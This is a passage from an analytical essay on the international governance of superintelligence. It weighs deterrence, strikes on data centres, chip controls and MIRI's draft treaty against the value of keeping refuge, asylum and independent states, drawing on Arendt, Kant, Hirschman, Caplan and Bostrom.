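Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI systems were clearly and rapidly improving themselves. An early threat would therefore be hard to believe, and waiting for better evidence would make a threat much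 more likely to lead to war.

Misjudgement adds to the danger, because AI progress is so easy to misread that both sides might expect to win. A state might fire first in a crisis if it feared, even mistakenly, that its rival's AI could find its nuclear submarines. A large share of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could already end up fighting.

Barnett is more optimistic about enforcement. He argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish others. This may be true of the founders, but it is less convincing for a country that joined to keep its supply of chips, since its membership is little evidence that it fears superintelligence.

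Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence works only if the governments involved share some basic beliefs about the danger, and that a government that misunderstands the rules could set off a crisis. They expect any deterrent balance to be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. But they also think an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they could not determine which risk is greater.

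Threats are therefore a poor way to bring in either the United States or China. The START treaties are a better precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, because each wanted limits on the other. Two governments that both feared superintelligence could make a similar bargain, then jointly press smaller states to join.

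### What a strike would destroy

Milder sabotage, such as tampering with models, would come before bombing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents. North Korea still built its bomb, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme.

Like nuclear facilities, the largest data centres are fixed, visible targets, and an attack gives the owner a reason to disperse what survives, as Iraq did after Osirak. Openness can also expose a country to attack. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's working centrifuges to Natanz and Fordow, and both sites were bombed in June 2025. MIRI cites this to show that gathering equipment in a few places makes it easier to strike. A hold-out that recognised this risk would be reluctant to declare its chips or keep them together.

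Chip supply is the most important difference in the attackers' favour. Iraq could train more scientists and build new equipment after 1981, but a country under a working embargo could not replace thousands of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if existing chips and the factories that make them were gone. If the embargo leaked, the delay could shrink to the few months a fast builder needs to put up a new data centre.

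A strike before or during training might stop an AI project, but a strike afterwards would destroy only the machines. Training a frontier model normally leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, so the owner could run a copy elsewhere. According to Barnett, proving that someone has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. Inspectors looking for Iran's enriched uranium know how many kilograms are missing, whereas inspectors looking for copies of a model may not know how many exist.

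Targets are also harder to identify for AI than for nuclear weapons. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies do most AI work, and a data centre used for a banned training run may also serve hospitals and banks. MIRI expects that members could usually shut down a data centre without much collateral damage. That seems plausible for an isolated site, but data centres are often near cities, and if members struck one that turned out to be running only ordinary services, their next accusation would be harder to believe.

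## What is lost when no state can stay outside

If pressure led every state to join an AI agreement or obey it for fear of the consequences, no outsider could undo the members' restraint. But nobody could escape the agreement's reach either, including people with good reason to try, such as an engineer whose government wants to silence her.

### Three kinds of refuge

States outside a common order can shelter people who flee it and try policies it forbids. They may also have enough power to resist the order if its leaders abuse their position. Few states do all of this. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, has taken in large numbers of Nicaraguans but could not hold off a great power. North Korea has nuclear weapons to hold one off, but it shelters almost nobody, and its own people are among those who most need refuge elsewhere.

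People can find shelter in a state that has joined a global treaty. When millions of Syrians fled the civil war, most went to Turkey, Lebanon and Jordan, which all belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They were safe there because separate governments admitted them and nothing in the Convention required its members to send refugees back. A treaty can therefore include every state and still leave people somewhere to flee, unless its members must hand people over or all have a reason to turn them away.

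| Form of pressure | Shelter for people | Room for different policies | Independent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing help or supplies | Unchanged | Remains, at a higher price | Weaker if defence depends on the supplies |
| Banning trade in the regulated goods | Unchanged | Narrower on that subject | Depends on what else the goods are used for |
| Sanctions on the wider economy | Harder to provide in a poorer country | Narrower on many subjects | Weaker, unless a strong ally helps |
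| Seizing ships | Mostly unchanged | Narrower where a policy depends on shipping | Weaker if the state must import its weapons |
| Accession under threat | Unchanged, unless the treaty requires members to return people | Gone on the treaty's subject | Loses whatever the treaty forbids |
| Air strikes | Worse, since war drives people out | Gone if the strikes succeed | Partly destroyed |

### The case for keeping an outside

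Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis and remained stateless until 1951, wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that people stripped of their citizenship between the wars had no government obliged to protect any of their rights, because no other state would admit them. In July 1938, 32 governments met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Germany and Austria, and nearly all declined to take many more. Having many independent states therefore does not help refugees if all of them close their borders. Arendt did not expect a world government to solve the problem, because she feared it might decide, even by majority vote, that humanity would be better off without some of its members, who would then have no other state to turn to.

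In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defended the freedom to live under different rules, arguing that people disagree about justice and no single authority is entitled to settle the matter for everyone. He preferred many separate authorities that tolerate one another and let their members leave. An authority's mistakes then harm mainly its own members, and others can see the results. Critics such as Susan Moller Okin replied that the people who most need to leave a community, such as women brought up without money or schooling, are often the least able to. The argument also assumes that harm stays within the community, as it does with a bad school system, but an escaped virus can spread to other communities.

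People who can leave may also get a better hearing when they stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that complaints ("voice") carry more weight when the complainers could leave ("exit"), though easy exit can also deprive a failing organisation of its best critics. East Germany experienced both effects. Before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, opponents of the government could move west, and few stayed to organise. In the autumn of 1989, tens of thousands left through Hungary, and their departure helped bring crowds onto the streets of Leipzig, where some chanted that they were staying. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in 1989.

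The ten-state example shows how much a member's threat to leave is worth. When all ten states belong to the treaty, each gets 4, and a state that left would get 0. The others could therefore worsen a member's terms by almost 4 without giving it a reason to leave. If an outsider lost 2 for each member instead of 1, a state that left would get −9, and the others could worsen its terms by almost 13. A harsher penalty for staying out brings in more reluctant states, but it also makes them easier to mistreat once they have joined.

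Kant denied that states may force one another into a common state, and he also thought such a state would govern badly. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he warned that if one power absorbed all the others, laws would lose their force as its territory grew, producing a "soulless despotism" that finally collapsed into anarchy. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) traces the warning to Kant's account of how bad governments improve. Subjects learn to criticise their rulers by arguing in public about decisions that affect them, and rulers allow some freedom because they need a productive economy to compete with rival states. In a world state, most people would lose interest in decisions made so far away, and the rulers would have no rivals. Kant wrote that the danger of war was the only thing still moderating despotism.

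Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, read Kant as objecting only to a world state created by force. Fang replied that Kant thought most states had begun in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. A world state that had conquered its last hold-outs would be objectionable on either reading, so the disagreement matters little in that case. An AI treaty whose members kept their armies and went on competing would be very different from such a state.

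Kant expected universal despotism to fall apart, but the economist Bryan Caplan feared that it might last. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), he argued that totalitarian governments have weakened partly because their leaders could see freer countries doing better. Freer countries do not always have this effect, and North Korea has survived for decades beside a much richer neighbour by keeping its people from learning about it. But a totalitarian world government would face no such comparison, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising within a thousand years and then lasting for a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one.

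### When an outside may be intolerable

The strongest argument against leaving any place ungoverned is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher, considers the possibility that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments gain much stronger powers. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states cannot stop every individual from committing grave crimes, no institution reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at the cost of their own lives.

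Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. Governments could not remove all the glass and metal, and a handful of murderers could destroy many cities. He thinks that if one person could just as easily start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to police it. Tolerating different policies, as Kukathas does, would then be very dangerous, because one state's mistake would kill people in other states.

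His remedy is extremely effective policing within each state, combined with global institutions strong enough to deal with governments that refuse to sign. He illustrates the policing with a device that everyone wears around the neck, which sends video and sound to computers that look for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system would leave critics of a government nowhere to hide, at home or abroad. The global institutions would limit the independent power that might resist them.

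Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure it is not. He sets aside the drawbacks of his remedy as already well known, without claiming they are minor. His argument is more convincing for a known danger than for an unknown one. Once people know which virus or machine is dangerous, they can write a ban that covers little else. A power to stop inventions nobody has made yet cannot be limited to one subject in advance, so it threatens all three kinds of refuge.

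In MIRI's reply to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, including the central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. But they think an unrestrained race is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight.

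The reply assumes that people could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts anyone will soon be able to do, so it is aimed mainly at readers who are less worried about losing control. It is a good argument for them, since no treaty would restrain the few people in charge. But it compares the agreement only with an unrestrained race. A looser agreement might prevent both a private monopoly and some of the abuses that Scher and colleagues concede.

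Caplan's guesses allow a rough comparison. Suppose an unrestrained race carries a 10% risk of extinction, an AI treaty would cut that to 2%, and a lasting world tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The treaty would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of such a tyranny by more than 8 percentage points. Caplan's estimate of that chance is about 25 points higher under one world government than under many independent states. The treaty would therefore have to make a world government about 32 points more likely to reach that threshold, which seems unlikely for a ban on large training runs. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 1 in 1,000 should be much more cautious, because making a world government 0.4 points more likely would be enough to cancel the benefit. The race could also end in a world government run by whoever won it, which supports MIRI's case.

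### What the AI draft would leave

In the 1990s, a government outside the ozone treaty could not trade CFCs, or a short list of products containing them, with members. It kept its army, its universities and the rest of its foreign trade. It could still make CFCs for use at home, and its residents could keep using old refrigerators without moving abroad. The ban limited its policy on one subject and hardly affected its power.

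MIRI's draft also denies outsiders certain goods, but those goods are computer chips, which have many more uses. The controls extend to ordinary chips used in phones, cars and weapons. If AI becomes as important to wealth and war as MIRI expects, an outsider without AI chips would gradually lose the ability to resist the members on any subject. *If Anyone Builds It* states openly that non-members are denied this access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

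Members could lose some of their independence too. Article VII allows inspectors to rely on mechanisms inside the chips, including remote controls that let the Executive Council switch them off if it cannot verify how a country is using them. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would hold those controls at first. A smaller country whose banks and hospitals depended on those chips might hesitate to oppose either government on issues unrelated to AI. The two powers would still check each other, much as Kant hoped rival states would, because the council acts only when they agree, but other members would have little protection against something both powers wanted.

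The controls on research affect people more directly. Members would have to ban some work on AI methods and chip design, as well as teaching, publishing or funding it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other member countries, track where they work, and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. They suggest that members might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. No member would then be a safe destination for someone accused of it, rightly or wrongly.

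The asylum that Article X promises to whistleblowers could cover an official who revealed that a member had bombed a harmless data centre, since the bombing would also breach the agreement, but not a scientist persecuted for arguing publicly that the research ban was a mistake. The article also seriously contradicts itself by requiring the agency both to protect informants' identities and to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese or American project could therefore be exposed to the government she had accused.

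### Narrow subjects and expiry dates

Limiting a regime to one subject protects all three kinds of refuge. The ozone treaty has kept to its subject, although it now covers gases that harm the climate but not the ozone layer. Other bodies have expanded much further. The Financial Action Task Force began with the laundering of drug money, then added terrorist financing in 2001 and the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012, and no treaty limits what it can add next. US arms-export rules restricted ordinary encryption software until 1996.

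A narrow definition can also make a treaty easier to evade. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban covering only machine learning would encourage researchers to develop other routes to superintelligence. They therefore use a definition of AI that they concede may be too broad, and let the agency revise the boundaries of banned research. Its director could tighten some limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. If every later extension had to name a particular technique, and lapsed unless a vote of all the members confirmed it, the agency could act quickly with less risk of the ban growing permanently.

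Expiry dates give dissatisfied members a regular opportunity to bargain. Governments agreed to the NPT for 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons won new promises on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East, but gave up the chance to let the treaty lapse if those promises were not kept. The 1991 START treaty ran for 15 years and its successor, New START, for ten, with one extension of up to five. Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement. If members could not then agree on conditions for resuming development, the agreement would either be extended for two years or end.

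Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to align advanced AI with human values. Finke warns that companies could use the time before a known expiry date to prepare for faster development, and that interested parties could jointly influence the decision on renewal. A fixed term also lets a state end enforcement by refusing to extend it. Russia closed the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea this way, though the sanctions continued because they had no expiry date. The opposite problem arose with the sanctions imposed on Iraq in 1990, which any permanent member of the Security Council could keep in force by vetoing their repeal. Monitoring could reasonably continue until members vote to stop it, while penalties lapse unless renewed by vote.

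### Outside review

A body that can punish people or states should not be the only judge of whether it punished the right ones. In 2001 the UN committee for sanctions on al-Qaida and the Taliban put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list, and the European Union froze his assets. He had no way to see or challenge the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him because it violated his right to defend himself. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests to be taken off the list, and in 2012 the committee removed Kadi.

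The court could do this because it belonged to a separate legal order that did not treat the Council's decisions as beyond question. Independent institutions can therefore provide a check even where every state belongs to the UN. The reform was limited because the ombudsperson deals only with that one list. Governments also dislike giving outsiders secret intelligence, and a court may take years to rule when members believe they must act within days. An AI agreement could let members urgently freeze a suspect's chips before any hearing, but require them to release the chips unless they gave their evidence to independent judges by a fixed deadline. This safeguard would not work for an air strike, which no later ruling could undo.

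### A right to leave

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, states generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless its parties meant to allow it. Article X of the NPT allows withdrawal, and only one state, North Korea, has used it. North Korea's case shows the danger that a state can build up knowledge and equipment as a member and then leave. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI.

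Withdrawal can also improve a regime. Bolivia left the 1961 UN drug convention in 2012 because it banned the traditional chewing of coca leaf. Bolivia rejoined the next year with a reservation allowing the practice. Blocking the reservation would have required objections from one third of members, and far fewer objected.

A state leaving MIRI's agreement would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This would leave it weaker than if it had never joined, so threatening to leave would give it little leverage in negotiations. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could go further by installing switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. In 2009, the Security Council recommended a milder measure, encouraging suppliers of nuclear goods to reserve the right to take them back if the buyer left the NPT. A departing member of an AI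 agreement could similarly return what it had obtained through membership and keep what it had before. This would make withdrawal a more credible threat, but it would also leave more chips beyond inspection, which MIRI would consider unacceptable.

### Open membership and asylum

If no state can stay outside the treaty, every state needs a real say in how it is run. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website gives every member one vote in a conference that elects ten of the council's 15 members. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members outside the council may propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council need not accept their proposals. Wider membership also poses risks for enforcement. A state might join to build up a chip industry and then leave, so Scher and colleagues' draft requires the council's approval before one member sells chip-making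 equipment to another. Members could guard against this by limiting sales to new members without limiting those members' votes.

Asylum is the easiest refuge to keep, because a regime can ban dangerous work everywhere without sending everyone accused of it back to their own governments. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion, but Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment to cover AI whistleblowers. The United States has long admitted people for what they know. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 people a year, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

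International police cooperation can put the protection of asylum at risk. In 2012 Spanish police detained Petr Silaev, a Russian activist to whom Finland had given asylum, because Russia had sought him through Interpol. Spain refused to extradite him, and Interpol later adopted a policy of withdrawing notices against recognised refugees if the countries they had fled had requested the notices.

Asylum conflicts with enforcement when the person fleeing knows how to build what the treaty bans. The 1997 UN convention against terrorist bombings offers a workable compromise. Under it, a suspect cannot avoid extradition by calling a bombing a political offence, but a state may refuse to hand over anyone it has good reason to think would be punished for their politics, religion or nationality. Under a similar rule, a country could shelter an AI researcher from a vindictive government, try her itself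 if there was evidence of a crime, and stop her from continuing the banned work.
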